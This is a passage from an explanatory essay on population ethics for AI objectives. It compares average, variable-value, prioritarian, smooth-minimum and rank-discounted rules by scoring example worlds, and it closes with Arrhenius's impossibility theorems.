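Grill assigns each person to the year of her birth because it is the only option that later events can't change. If people were instead counted in every year they live, an early death could raise the total score even though it made the person's own life worse. Suppose one person lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 90, and another can either live to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 50 or die at 70 with 48. If both live to 80, the average is 70 in each of the 80 years, and the yearly averages sum to 5,600. If the second person dies at 70,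 the average is 69 for 70 years and then 90 for ten years, and the sum is 5,730. Assigning people to the year of their death has a similar fault.

The drawback is that the timing of births now matters in itself. Suppose one person at 90 is born in the first year and one at 10 in the second. Adding a third person at 90 leaves the sum at 100 if she is born in the first year but raises it to 140 if she is born in the second. Grill doesn't mind this, since he thinks it better for every generation to do fairly well than for one to do well and another badly. But he objects to the effect of empty years. If people at 100 are born in the first and third years and nobody is born in the second, the sum is 200, but moving one birth into the empty year raises it to 300. He therefore replaces each year's average with an average over the 31 years around it.

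Adding over time also brings back a version of the repugnant conclusion, as Hurka noticed in 1982. One generation at welfare 10 scores less than 51 generations at 0.2. In Grill's example, where 1 is barely above neutral and 1,000 is about the best possible life, five million years of people at 1,000 score the same as five billion years of people at 1. Grill is inclined to accept this because he thinks the survival of humanity matters in a way that its size does not. Anyone who can't accept it could give extra weight to periods with high averages.

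The proposal doesn't help with the other objections. Having only one person alive at a time can still be better than having a large population, and a bad life still raises the average if contemporary lives are even worse. The value of a person's life still depends on how her contemporaries are doing. Grill finds this tolerable for future people. For example, he thinks the benefit of a trust fund for somebody born in 2207 may well be worth half as much if we learn that twice as many people will be born that year as we expected. He rejects it for people who already exist, because he thinks their welfare matters in its own right. He therefore restricts averaging to future lives with positive welfare, and leaves open what rule should cover existing people and bad lives and how to combine the two rules.

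### Variable-value views

Another possibility is to let extra people count, but for less and less. Hurka introduced *variable-value views* in 1983, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng discussed one under the name Theory X′ in 1989. In the simpler version, the value of a population is its average welfare multiplied by a number that depends on its size:

V = average welfare × g(n).

The function g rises with n, but by smaller and smaller steps, and never passes some upper limit. A convenient choice is g(n) = n/(n + k), where k is a constant. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* uses this function with k equal to a billion. For our small worlds, a k of 5 shows more clearly how it works:

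| World | Average | g(n) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| B | 7.5 | 0.80 | 6.00 |
| A+ | 7 | 0.80 | 5.60 |
| E | 11 | 0.17 | 1.83 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.995 | 0.20 |

E has dropped to fourth place, so the view no longer ranks a lone happy person above a happy community. It also avoids the repugnant conclusion, because g never reaches 1 and so no population at 0.2 can score more than 0.2, however large.

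With this choice of g, the score is the total divided by n + 5. Adding a person gives a new score between the old score and her own welfare, so she improves the world exactly when her welfare is above the old score. That old score is therefore the threshold, which is 1.83 in E, 6.67 in A, and almost exactly 10 in a world of a million people with welfare 10. Adding most happy lives improves a small world, roughly as on the total view, but in a large world a new person's welfare has to be above roughly the average.

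The ranking depends on what counts as a large population. Raising k from 5 to 20 puts B first and moves A below A+. With k at a billion, all five worlds count as tiny and Z is best again. The theory doesn't specify what k should be.

The view still leads to the sadistic conclusion, since adding one person at −5 to A gives a higher score (5.94) than adding ten people at 4 (5.60). It also still counts adding ten people at −5 to a world of ten people at −10 as an improvement, from −6.67 to −6. The Egyptology objection still applies too, because adding the child at 8 to A raises the score if no one else has ever lived, but lowers it if 90 people at 12 lived in the past.

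### When most people are unaffected

The Egyptology objection may seem to be about a remote theoretical possibility. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that the dependence on other people has large practical effects. They use the term *background population* for the lives that will exist, at the same welfare levels, whatever we choose. Suppose it has N members with an average welfare of c, and we add n people with an average of x. The overall average becomes

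c + n(x − c) / (N + n).

If N is much larger than n, N + n is nearly the same for all our options. The ranking therefore depends on n(x − c), which is the total welfare of the added people after subtracting c from each person's welfare. A critical-level view with a critical level of c uses the same score.

We can check this by adding each of our five worlds to a background of a million people, first with everyone in the background at 0 and then with everyone at 3. The last two columns give the change in the overall average, in millionths:

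| World | Average alone | Background at 0 | Background at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 11 | +11 | +8 |
| A | 10 | +100 | +70 |
| A+ | 7 | +140 | +80 |
| B | 7.5 | +150 | +90 |
| Z | 0.2 | +200 | −2,797 |

With the background at 0, the average view gives the same scores as the total view. E is now the worst world to add and Z the best. With the background at 3, the average view gives almost exactly the same scores as a critical level of 3.

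Tarsney and Thomas also calculate how large the background must be before an average view has to agree with the critical-level view about a given pair of options. For A and Z, with the background at 0, the threshold is 980 people, and above it adding Z is better. Variable-value views converge in the same way, but there is no general figure for how many people that takes, because g can stay close to a straight line up to any population size.

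The real background is enormous if animals count. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that there have been at least 10¹¹ wild mammals at any one time, and assume, very cautiously, that only a tenth of them died each year. Over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, that gives

10¹¹ × 0.1 × 6.6 × 10⁷ = 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals.

A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. By comparison, fewer than 10¹⁰ humans are alive today. If the human population stayed near its present size for another billion years, about 10¹⁷ more people would live.

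Most of these animals were small and died young, so Tarsney and Thomas think their average welfare was probably close to zero, and perhaps slightly below it. If so, the average view comes close to the total view in practice, and it no longer protects against the AI that creates beings at 0.2, because each of these beings is above the average of everyone who has ever lived and so raises it. If the animals' average was −0.1, even creating a being at −0.05 would count as an improvement.

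The same reasoning changes how much the average view values human survival. Tarsney and Thomas imagine a present generation of 10¹⁰ people at welfare 1, and 10¹⁷ future people at welfare 2 who will live only if we avoid a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is one half, and the background is at 0. They ask how much average welfare the present generation should give up for a small reduction in that chance. For a reduction of one in a billion, their results come to the following:

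| Rule | Background population | Acceptable loss of welfare per person |
|---|---|---|
| Average view | none | 0.000000002 |
| Average view | 10¹³ | 0.000004 |
| Average view | 10²⁰ | 0.02 |
| Critical level of 0 | any | 0.02 |

On the average view, the number of future people hardly matters if there is no background population. Adding 10²⁰ background lives makes the average view match the critical-level view, and it then implies that each person alive should give up 2% of her welfare for this tiny reduction in risk.

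A defender of averaging could say that a mouse should count for less than a person. Tarsney and Thomas reply that even if we weight animals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the weighted population of mammals alone is still about 10¹³, a thousand times the present human population. The second row of the table uses this figure as the background population. It is large enough to matter a great deal, but too small to make the average view agree with the critical-level view about the far future.

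The defender could also tell each decision-maker to ignore everyone she can't affect because they lived in the past or are too far away. This would also exclude the Egyptians, but it can make people who share the same values work against each other. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, two agents each want the highest average among people alive at or after the time of their own choice. The first chooses between creating someone at 0, who will die before the second agent acts, and someone at −1, who will still be alive. The second then chooses between creating three people at 5 and one person at 6.

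If the first agent creates the person at 0, the second ignores him and creates one person at 6. The first agent, who still counts him, gets an average of 3. If the first agent creates the person at −1, the second has to count her and does better by creating three people at 5. The average is then 3.5 for both agents, so the first chooses to create the person at −1. Both would prefer the person at 0 followed by three people at 5, which gives an average of 3.75 by the first agent's count and 5 by the second's.

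Tarsney and Thomas mainly present the result about backgrounds as showing that the choice between rules matters less than people think. The result also weakens one of the main reasons for choosing an average or variable-value view, though it doesn't refute averaging. People adopt these views largely to avoid the repugnant conclusion without counting good lives as bad. But with a large background at 0, a similar problem returns, as in the example from Budolfson and Spears. With a large background at a positive level, adding enough people whose lives are barely worth living is worse than adding any given number of people whose lives are miserable. A critical-level view has only one of these two problems, depending on where it sets the level.

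### Not knowing how many people there are

Averaging also gives strange results when we are unsure how many people exist. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* uses the example of Ava, an average utilitarian who thinks there is a one in a billion chance that solipsism is true and she is the only conscious being. If it is false, she thinks the welfare of 10¹⁸ beings counts. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units each to a thousand others.

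If the others exist, helping them raises average welfare by 10⁶/10¹⁸, or 10⁻¹². If they don't, taking the unit for herself raises the average by 1. The chance that they don't exist is one in a billion, so the expected gain from taking the unit is 10⁻⁹, a thousand times the expected gain from helping the others. If Ava maximises expected average welfare, she therefore acts selfishly, even though she is almost certain that this does far less good.

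Under a variable-value view with k set to a billion, Ava should help the others in this case, because the view gives much less weight to a world with one inhabitant. But the problem returns if she thinks there are 10²² others and can give only one unit each to a thousand of them.

The difficulty would remain even if we told Ava to ignore very small probabilities. Suppose an AI is 99% sure that the universe will eventually contain 10⁵⁰ beings, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will contain only 10²⁰. Any given benefit raises the average 10³⁰ times as much in the smaller universe. If the AI maximised expected average welfare, it would plan almost entirely for the smaller universe, even though it thought that case unlikely.

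### Living every life in turn

All the rules so far turn each person's life into a number and then combine the numbers. Cleo Nardo proposes combining the lives first and then asking what a person would choose. Under an *aggregative principle*, a planner acts as a self-interested human would if she faced the outcomes of everyone in the population, combined in some way into a single prospect. Harsanyi's observer is one example, since she faces all the lives as a lottery. The philosopher John Rawls described another, in which the chooser knows that she could be anyone but doesn't know how likely she is to be each person.

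Nardo's favourite is *live every life once*, a thought experiment that the philosopher William MacAskill also used in 2022. The planner imagines living every life there will ever be, in order of birth. One function, ζ, turns each possible society into a personal prospect, and another, Π, models which of these prospects a self-interested human might choose. The planner may choose any society whose prospect is among them. A utilitarian planner would instead assign each society a number and pick the society with the highest.

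Nardo proves that the two approaches agree under certain conditions. If the person maximises utility and values a series of lives at the sum of their separate values, living every life once amounts to the total view. If she maximises utility and values a lottery at its expected value, Harsanyi's version amounts to the average view. Real people satisfy these conditions only roughly. Nardo thinks they come closer to satisfying the condition for lotteries than the one for series, because they care about novelty and about whether things get better or worse over time.

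Suppose each life in our worlds lasts 80 years. E is then 80 years at a very high level, A is 800 years at a slightly lower one, and Z is 80,000 years that are only just worth having. Most people would probably choose A over E, contrary to the average view, because they would give up a little quality for ten times as much life. Many would also choose A over Z, contrary to the total view.

One way to get this pattern is to assume that people care less about what happens later. If each successive life counts for 10% less than the one before, the value of a series is

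w₁ + 0.9w₂ + 0.81w₃ + …

E then scores 11, A scores 65.1, B scores 65.9 and Z scores 2. Even infinitely many lives at 0.2 would score no more than 2. As with a variable-value view, each extra life at a given level adds less than the one before, but here a life's weight depends on its place in the series.

This makes the score depend on the order of the lives. A+ scores 74.2 if the ten people at 10 come first and 48.8 if the ten at 4 do. It can even lead the planner to make everyone worse off. Suppose that under one policy Ann is born first, with welfare 5, and Bob second, with welfare 10, for a score of 14. Under another, Bob is born first, with welfare 9.8, and Ann second, with welfare 4.9, for a score of 14.2. The planner prefers the second policy, though it is worse for both of them. Nardo concedes that such cases can arise, and expects human psychology to limit how bad they get.

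In return, the planner can never choose something that no human would choose, whatever the consequences. Suppose no self-interested person would torture somebody innocent, however much she stood to gain. Then a planner who copies her won't do it either, even if ζ is badly specified. A system that maximises a utility function has no such limit, because any option would be the best one under some set of consequences. Nardo also thinks it is easier to learn Π from evidence about how people choose than to write down a utility function containing everything we care about.

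Π also contains people's mistakes, which Nardo considers the most severe objection to the approach. If a person's preferences are circular, as in Armstrong's example of the mousse and the pies, a planner that copies them may lose a little each time it changes policy and end up back at the policy it started with. The planner would also copy incomplete preferences, sensitivity to how a choice is worded, plans that change for no reason, and people's weak response to large numbers, if that is a mistake.

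Nardo considers correcting Π so that it models a better-informed and more consistent person, but prefers a realistic human, on the grounds that people muddle through well enough most of the time and a planner who copied them should too. There are many ways to idealise somebody, and the more we correct a person, the less clear it is why her choices should have authority over us. A perfectly consistent person would also be closer to the abstract maximiser that the approach was meant to replace.

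That hope is reasonable for choices that resemble the ones people actually face, but much less reasonable for population questions. Nobody has had to choose between 800 excellent years and 80,000 barely tolerable ones, so there is no behaviour for Π to copy, and whoever builds the model has to decide how a person would answer.

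## Giving most weight to the worst off

In a fixed population, the total and average views both treat raising one person from 0 to 1 as no more important than raising another from 10 to 11. Many people think the first gain matters more because it goes to someone who has less. A rule can reflect this by giving extra weight to people whose lives go badly. The most extreme version judges a world only by its worst life. A smooth minimum comes close to that but still depends a little on everyone else.

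### A smooth minimum within one person

Armstrong proposed the smooth minimum for a different problem, combining one person's preferences. He values reducing both existential risk and poverty, and would weight the two, add them up and work on whichever does more good, even if that meant dropping the other. He also values being generous and reading interesting books, but would object to giving up either one entirely. He calls these *identity preferences*, meaning preferences about the sort of person one wants to be, and would rather combine them with a smooth minimum.

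Suppose somebody has ten free hours to divide between generosity and reading. Each hour of generosity adds 1 to her utility for generosity, and each hour of reading adds 1.2 to her utility for reading. The sum of the two utilities is highest, at 12, if she reads for all ten hours. Five hours of each gives utilities of 5 and 6, for a sum of 11. Armstrong's smooth minimum gives almost 0 for ten hours of reading and about 5.3 for the even split.

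*Full toy model for preference learning*, a worked example of his procedure, applies the idea to a robot that sorts objects into bins alongside a second robot. When asked in advance, the first robot gives equal weight to its own output and the other's. Halfway through the job, it puts its own output first until it has caught up, and after that it has no preference about which of them does more. The post uses a smoothed minimum to represent this later attitude, which is still the preference of one robot rather than both.

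Using a smooth minimum across people needs its own justification. The person with ten free hours gets both the generosity and the reading, and she wants them balanced. But if an AI balances one person's welfare against another's, some people lose so that others can gain, and the losers may never have wanted a balance. The number of people can also change, whereas the ten-hours example always has two utilities. Several formulas that work equally well for a fixed list of utilities therefore give very different results for populations of varying size.

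### Three formulas

Armstrong's formula is a weighted mean in which a utility of u gets a weight proportional to e^(−u), so low values count for most. With equal weights otherwise, it becomes the following for n people:

S = (u₁e^(−u₁) + … + uₙe^(−uₙ)) / (e^(−u₁) + … + e^(−uₙ)).

For two people at 0 and x, the score is x/(eˣ + 1). It rises to about 0.28 when x is 1.28 and then falls. It is 0.14 when x is 3 and 0.0005 when x is 10, so making the better-off person happier can lower the score.

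A gain lowers the score whenever it goes to someone more than 1 above the score. In A+, the score is 4.01, and the ten people at 10 are far above that. An AI that maximised this formula could raise the score to 4.28 by taking 4.72 from each of them and destroying it, although nobody would be better off. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, and it is a standard complaint against rules that favour equality.

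The same formula causes problems in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, study the version that lies close to the highest value. Agents use it to estimate how good a situation is from the values of the available actions. They built a problem with only two states in which a common learning algorithm never reached stable estimates. The reason is closely related to levelling down. Raising every input by 1 raises the output by 1, so if raising some inputs by 1 lowers the output, then raising the rest by 1 as well must raise it by more than 1. Small errors can then grow instead of shrinking.

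Asadi and Littman recommend taking the logarithm of an average of exponentials. For a smooth minimum, the formula is

M = −(1/b) ln[(e^(−bu₁) + … + e^(−buₙ)) / n],

where b is a positive number that sets how much the lowest values dominate. This score never falls when somebody gains. It tends to the average as b approaches 0 and to the minimum as b grows, as the scores for A+ show:

| b | Score of A+ |
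|---|---|
| close to 0 | 7.00 |
| 0.1 | 6.56 |
| 1 | 4.69 |
| 10 | 4.07 |
| very large | 4.00 |

If everyone in a world is equally well off, the world's score is their welfare level, regardless of population size. E therefore scores 11, A 10, B 7.5 and Z 0.2. A+ scores 4.69, so the ranking is the same as on the average view. The formula also leads to the sadistic conclusion. With b at 1, adding one person at −0.1 to A gives a score of 2.30, while adding a thousand people at 0.1 gives 0.11.

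In a large population, the score can exceed the lowest welfare level by as much as ln(n)/b, which is 22.8 for eight billion people when b is 1. If one person is at −10 and all the others are at 10, the score is 9.94, so her welfare barely affects it. If she is at −20, the score drops to 2.80. A designer who wants the worst-off person's welfare to dominate the score has to increase b as the population grows.

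The usual formula in machine learning leaves out the division by n:

−(1/b) ln[e^(−bu₁) + … + e^(−buₙ)].

This is harmless when the number of people is fixed, because it lowers every score by the same amount. When the number can change, every extra person adds a positive term inside the logarithm and so lowers the score, even if her welfare is 1,000. A system that maximised this formula would therefore prevent all further births. With b at 1, world E scores 11, A 7.70, B 4.50, A+ 1.69 and Z −6.71.

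The obvious fix for anyone who thinks additional good lives are valuable is to multiply M by the number of people. But this makes Z best again, with a score of 200, compared with 150 for B, 100 for A, 93.8 for A+ and 11 for E.

### Prioritarianism

Without the division, the formula ranks worlds by adding up −e^(−bu) for each person, a term that is negative at every level of welfare. If we add 1 to each person's term, a life at 0 contributes nothing and a life worth living contributes a positive amount. With b at 1, each life then contributes 1 − e^(−u).

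The result is a form of *prioritarianism*. Tarsney and Thomas define a prioritarian view as one that values a population at

V = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ),

where f is strictly increasing and concave, so that an extra unit of welfare never adds more at a higher level than at a lower one. They describe the intuition behind it: one more unit of welfare for a very badly off person has greater moral value than one more unit for someone who is already very well off.

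Suppose an AI can raise Ann's welfare from 1 to 2 or Bob's from 10 to 11. On the total view, the two options are equally good. Helping Ann seems better, and it would still seem better if she lived on an island and had never heard of Bob. Prioritarianism fits this thought well because it values her gain according to how well off she is herself. It never recommends levelling down, since f always rises with welfare. It also satisfies separability, so a planner doesn't need to know the welfare of people its choice won't affect, such as the ancient Egyptians.

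The choice of f determines how much priority the worse off get. With f(u) = 1 − e^(−u), it takes 22,027 people rising from 10 to 11 to outweigh one person falling from 1 to 0, while on the total view it takes two. Someone who thinks that no number of such gains could outweigh that loss would need a rule closer to a strict minimum.

For population questions, prioritarianism makes the problem with Z worse. With the same f, A scores 10 and Z scores 181. On this view, 56 people at 0.2 are enough to outweigh A, compared with 501 on the total view, because f gives little weight to most of what makes the lives in A excellent. A prioritarian can subtract a critical level, but then lives worth living below that level count as bad.

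Dividing by n doesn't reliably prevent this either. Tarsney and Thomas prove that various egalitarian rules converge with prioritarianism when the background population is large enough, and the smooth minimum M does too. If a million people live at 0 whatever we do, adding A to them raises M by 10 millionths and adding Z raises it by 181 millionths, where 10 and 181 are the prioritarian scores of A and Z.

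#### The conflict with Harsanyi

The main theoretical objection is that giving more weight to the worse off can violate ex ante Pareto, the principle in Harsanyi's theorem that a prospect better for someone and worse for nobody is better overall. For example, Ann is the only person affected by a choice between welfare of 4 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 10. If the value of a gamble to her is its average welfare, the gamble is better for her, with an average of 5. But an AI that maximises the expected value of √w, where w is welfare, assigns 2 to the certain outcome and 1.58 to the gamble, so it chooses the option that is worse for the only person affected.

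A prioritarian might reply by applying f to each person's expected welfare. Ann's gamble is then worth √5, or 2.24, and the AI chooses it. But this version can rank an option higher even though it is certain to turn out worse. Suppose one policy leaves Ann at 9 and Bob at 1, for a score of 3 + 1 = 4. Under another, a coin toss decides who gets 9 and who gets 0.9. Each has an expected welfare of 4.95, so the second policy scores 4.45 and ranks higher, but the outcome scores only 3.95 whichever way the coin lands.

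Another reply is to accept the conflict with ex ante Pareto. People who care about how lives actually turn out may think an AI should sometimes refuse to gamble with somebody's welfare, even if the odds are in her favour. This position is consistent but harder to defend when Ann is the only person involved than when a gamble would leave some people much worse off than others.

Sen and Weymark's objection suggests another way to avoid the conflict. If Ann's choices between gambles followed √w, the AI would choose as she does. But then, as Greaves replied to them, the dispute with Harsanyi would be mostly about words. To disagree with him about more than words, a prioritarian has to give up ex ante Pareto or accept the problem with the coin toss.

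### Soft maximin in learning agents

In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (2021), Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas tested concave functions of this kind on simple learning agents. Each agent had a performance objective, such as delivering bottles, and an alignment objective, such as not leaving dropped bottles on the floor. The agent applied the function to its estimated value for each objective and added the results, so that doing badly on one objective counted for more than doing well on the other. They compared four such functions with an existing method that uses a fixed threshold for the alignment objective.

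The experiments used four small grid environments, each in nine versions. One version had the original rewards, and the others multiplied one of the two rewards by a factor between 0.01 and 100. After 5,000 rounds of training, all the agents had learned the tasks about equally well, so the comparison was mainly of the mistakes they made while learning.

One of the new functions uses ln(x + 1) for gains and 1 − e^(−x) for losses. It generally matched or beat the threshold method when the size of the performance reward changed, most clearly in the environment where dropped bottles break. No method was clearly best when the alignment reward changed.

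The simpler function, 1 − e^(−x) for both gains and losses, did badly with large performance rewards. With that reward multiplied by 100 in the breakable-bottle environment, it scored −16.3 on average, compared with 5.4 for the function with the logarithm. Gains much above 1 barely increase the simpler function's value, while the penalty for losses grows exponentially.

This sensitivity to scale would also affect a system that applied the function to people. Multiplying every welfare level by 10 changes nothing on the total view, but it makes 1 − e^(−u) give far more priority to the worst off. We can learn little else about people from the experiments, because they had only two objectives and neither was a person's welfare. Smith and his co-authors do suggest that each objective could represent one person's preferences, in which case balancing the objectives would be a kind of fairness.

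They also point out a difficulty with a strict maximin rule, which chooses the action whose lowest score is highest. With dozens of objectives, nearly every action scores below zero on at least one, so the best option under the rule is usually to do nothing. They propose that the agent ask a human in such cases. The difficulty would be much greater with millions of people instead of dozens of objectives, since almost any policy makes someone slightly worse off. Researchers have since used maximin rules to train language models on feedback from groups of people who disagree.

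### Discounting by rank

Armstrong has also described a rule designed for populations, *ordered discounted utility*. It lines up everyone who ever lives from worst off to best off and gives each person a slightly smaller weight than the one before:

V = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …, with u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃ ≤ …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Armstrong offers the rule as a convenient example and expects a real population ethics to be more complicated.

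Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, develop a more general version, *rank-discounted utilitarianism*. Before weighting each person's welfare, they apply an increasing function to it and subtract the function's value at a critical level. If the function leaves welfare unchanged and the critical level is 0, their rule ranks worlds as Armstrong's does. They start the exponents at 1, so the worst-off person has a weight of γ instead of 1, but this doesn't affect the ranking because it multiplies every score by γ.

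With exponents starting at 0, the five worlds score as follows:

| World | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.0 | 65.1 | 95.6 | 99.6 |
| A+ | 8.0 | 48.8 | 124.7 | 138.4 |
| B | 15.0 | 65.9 | 136.6 | 148.6 |
| Z | 0.4 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 126.5 |
| E | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |

These are the scores for γ = 0.9 from living every life in turn, starting with the worst. The order now depends on welfare, so A+ has the same score whoever was born first. The rule also avoids the mistake about Ann and Bob. Welfare levels of 5 and 10 score 14, and levels of 4.9 and 9.8 score 13.7, so a policy that is worse for both of them can't score higher.

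#### How it avoids the repugnant conclusion

As with living every life in turn, no number of lives at 0.2 can score more than 2 at γ = 0.9, because the weights add up to at most 10. The limit rises as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.999 it is 200, which is why Z beats A in the last column. But 21 people at 10 score 208, more than any population at 0.2 can. For any γ below 1, some number of excellent lives is better than any number of lives barely worth living, which avoids the repugnant conclusion.

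Asheim and Zuber derive their rule from seven conditions. One requires, roughly, that whenever one population is better than another, there is some welfare level at which a population of equally well-off people can be as large as we like and still rank between the two. Critical-level views fail this condition because, on those views, adding enough people at a given level outweighs anything else.

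A drawback of giving most weight to the worst off is that adding happy people can make the world worse. A+ adds ten people at 4 to the ten in A, which lowers the score at γ = 0.9 from 65.1 to 48.8. The added people contribute 26.1, but they also move the original ten down the order, which reduces their contribution from 65.1 to 22.7. Adding one person to A improves it only if her welfare is above 6.5. In a world with far more people at 10, she would need almost 10.

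Asheim and Zuber reply that adding people at a low positive level of welfare can increase inequality, which is a common reason for doubting that mere addition is always harmless. They also cite a proof that a rule leads to something close to the repugnant conclusion if it never counts added happy people as a loss and always prefers an equal population with higher average welfare. Their rule meets the second condition, provided the function it applies to welfare is not too convex, so it has to give up the first to avoid that conclusion.

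Rank discounting handles bad lives better than averaging does. Adding someone whose life is not worth living always makes the world worse, even if everybody else is more miserable. When the critical level is 0, a population of good lives also never ranks below a population of terrible ones. The rule can still lead to a sadistic conclusion when we add people to an existing population. For example, adding one person at −0.5 to A scores 58.1, while adding ten people at 4 scores only 48.8. Armstrong thinks the name "sadistic conclusion" is misleading because both additions make the world worse, and the rule only ranks the smaller loss higher.

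#### Choosing the discount factor

Asheim and Zuber developed rank discounting partly for questions such as climate change, where the present generation might make a sacrifice for many later ones. Suppose there is one person in each generation, and each would have a welfare of 5. If the first person accepts 4 instead, everyone after her gets a little more. At γ = 0.9, the sacrifice is worth making if eight later people gain 0.2 each. If they gain only 0.1 each, it is not worth making, no matter how many of them there are. On the total view, enough later people would always justify the sacrifice, while a rule that considers only the welfare of the worst off person would never allow it.

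The discount factor also affects how many people an AI would create. Suppose again that it has 1,000 units of resources and that a person with r units has welfare √r. Under the total view, there is no best population size, because the total keeps rising as the AI divides the resources among more people. Under the average view, the best size is one. With γ = 0.9, the best size is twelve, with each person at welfare 9.1, for a score of 65.5. If the AI finds another million units, it still creates only twelve people and makes each of them far better off. With γ = 0.999, the best size is about 1,256. The AI would not add the simple beings with welfare 0.2, since each would lower the score.

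A factor γ that seems moderate for ten people is extreme for billions. At γ = 0.9, the thousandth-worst-off person has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Asheim and Zuber show that for any fixed γ, their rule agrees with *leximin* once the two populations being compared are copied enough times. Leximin compares the worst-off people first and the next worst-off only to break a tie. For the best-off of eight billion people to have 45% of the weight of the worst-off, γ has to be about 0.9999999999. If welfare is √r, the best population size at that γ is about 12.6 billion.

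So choosing γ largely means choosing how many people there should be, although γ looks like a setting for how much inequality matters. These are separate judgements, and the rule provides no reason to make both with one number.

### Objections to rank discounting

Rank discounting violates separability, which Pivato (2018), in *Rank-additive population axiology*, calls a major problem for all rules of this type. Suppose that an AI with γ = 0.9 can leave Ann at 2 and Bob at 10, for a score of 11, or Ann at 3 and Bob at 8.8, for a score of 10.92. It chooses the first. If we also count Carol, who lives far away and is at 5 either way, the scores become 14.6 and 14.63. The AI now chooses the second, because Carol ranks between Ann and Bob and so reduces Bob's weight.

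Asheim and Zuber keep part of the principle. An unaffected person does not affect the ranking if she is worse off than everyone affected, or if she is better off than all of them and the options have the same number of people. A million people at 0 therefore leave the ranking of A and Z unchanged, which is an advantage over averaging and over the smooth minimum M.

The Egyptology objection still applies when the unaffected people are better off. If nobody else has ever lived, having a child at 8 raises A's score from 65.1 to 66.6. If 90 people at 12 lived in the distant past, having the same child lowers the score from 107.0 to 104.3. Armstrong responds by ignoring the welfare of people the choice can't affect, and he says elegance is the principle he is most willing to sacrifice. This works for a single decision, but agents with the same values can then work against each other, as under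 averaging, because they ignore different people.

The limit that prevents the repugnant conclusion also applies to suffering. With γ = 0.9, a world of a hundred people at −10 scores −99.997, and a world of a million people at −10 scores −100. The additional 999,900 terrible lives lower the score by less than 0.003. Pivato describes the opposite intuition, that the trillionth life of terrible suffering adds as much evil to the world as the first. The limit on suffering seems a more serious fault than the treatment of A+, because a system that followed the rule would have almost no reason to prevent further suffering once enough people were suffering.

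Small gains can also outweigh huge losses. Spears and Budolfson observe in *Repugnant conclusions* that every way of ranking societies sometimes puts small changes for some people above large changes for others. Suppose that 200 people are below 5 and everyone else is at 10. Under rank discounting with γ = 0.9, giving the worst-off person an extra 0.0000001 outweighs lowering everyone at 10 to 5, even if there are trillions of them. Anyone who rejected the total view because many tiny benefits can outweigh large ones should find this at least as hard to accept.

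Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, make a similar case against variable-value views in general. They assume that adding happy people is an improvement in a few very weak cases, and make plausible assumptions about the size and welfare of the world's population over time. They conclude that, under these assumptions, variable-value views have implications that should seem repugnant to anyone who rejects the total view because of the repugnant conclusion.

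In 1991 the philosopher Theodore Sider described a rule that keeps the limit on good lives and still counts every added happy person as an improvement. It ranks people with good lives from best to worst, so the happiest person gets the largest weight, and it ranks bad lives separately, starting with the worst. With γ = 0.9, A+ scores 74.2, above A at 65.1, while Z still scores only 2. But B scores 65.9, so the rule ranks A+ above B even though B has more total welfare, divided equally.

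Pivato traces the difference to how a rule treats people who never exist. Asheim and Zuber's rule ranks only people who exist. Sider's rule in effect ranks everyone who could ever exist and gives a welfare of 0 to those who never do. Pivato shows that rules like Sider's always count an added happy life as good and an added miserable one as bad, but have to trade equality against avoiding the repugnant conclusion. Rules that rank only people who exist can easily favour equality and avoid that conclusion, but they almost always count some added happy lives as bad.

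## Combining several rules in one objective

Every rule so far has at least one implication that most people reject. The total view puts Z first, averaging puts E first, and a rank-discounted sum can count an added happy person as a loss. A designer could keep looking for a better formula or mix several rules, hoping that each will limit the others' excesses. Mixing looks more attractive if no formula is satisfactory, which a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius appears to prove.

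### Arrhenius's theorem

Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, considers theories that rank populations by the welfare of their members. He shows that any such theory, if it meets three reasonable conditions, implies at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, turns the conditions into conclusions as well and states the result informally. Every complete ranking of populations, meaning one that can compare any two of them, has at least one of these six implications:

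- *Repugnant conclusion*: enough lives barely worth living can outweigh any number of excellent ones.
- *Sadistic conclusion*: adding a few horribly tortured people to a very happy population can be better than adding a large number of people who are almost as happy as the rest.
- *Very anti-egalitarian conclusion*: a population where everyone is equally happy can be worse than one of the same size with less total welfare, a lower average and less equality.
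- *Anti-dominance*: one population can be better than another of the same size even though everyone in it is less happy.
- *Anti-addition*: adding a group of people can be bad when adding a larger and worse-off group would be better.
- *Extreme priority*: no number of excellent new lives can make up for one person falling from just above zero to just below it.

Eckersley also reports a simpler theorem by Arrhenius, a stronger version of the mere addition argument. Suppose that some population of excellent lives, say the ten people of A, is at least as good as every population of lives barely worth living.

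1. Raise the ten from 10 to 11 and add a very large number of people at 0.1. The original people all gain and the new lives are worth living, so the result should be no worse than A.
2. Bring everyone to 0.2. The ten lose a lot, but if there are enough people at 0.1, someone who cares about equality should think the result at least as good.
3. Raise everyone from 0.2 to 0.3. This is better for every single person, so it should be better overall.

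The final population is therefore better than A. But its members' lives are barely worth living, so A was supposed to be at least as good.

Anyone who accepts the repugnant conclusion can avoid this contradiction. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, observes that the earlier results all depend on ruling that conclusion out. One of his later theorems rules out only the *very repugnant conclusion*, which fewer people are willing to accept. According to this conclusion, a large population of blissful lives is worse than a world with ten times as many people in terrible agony, provided that enough other people there have lives barely worth living.

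### Leaving some comparisons open

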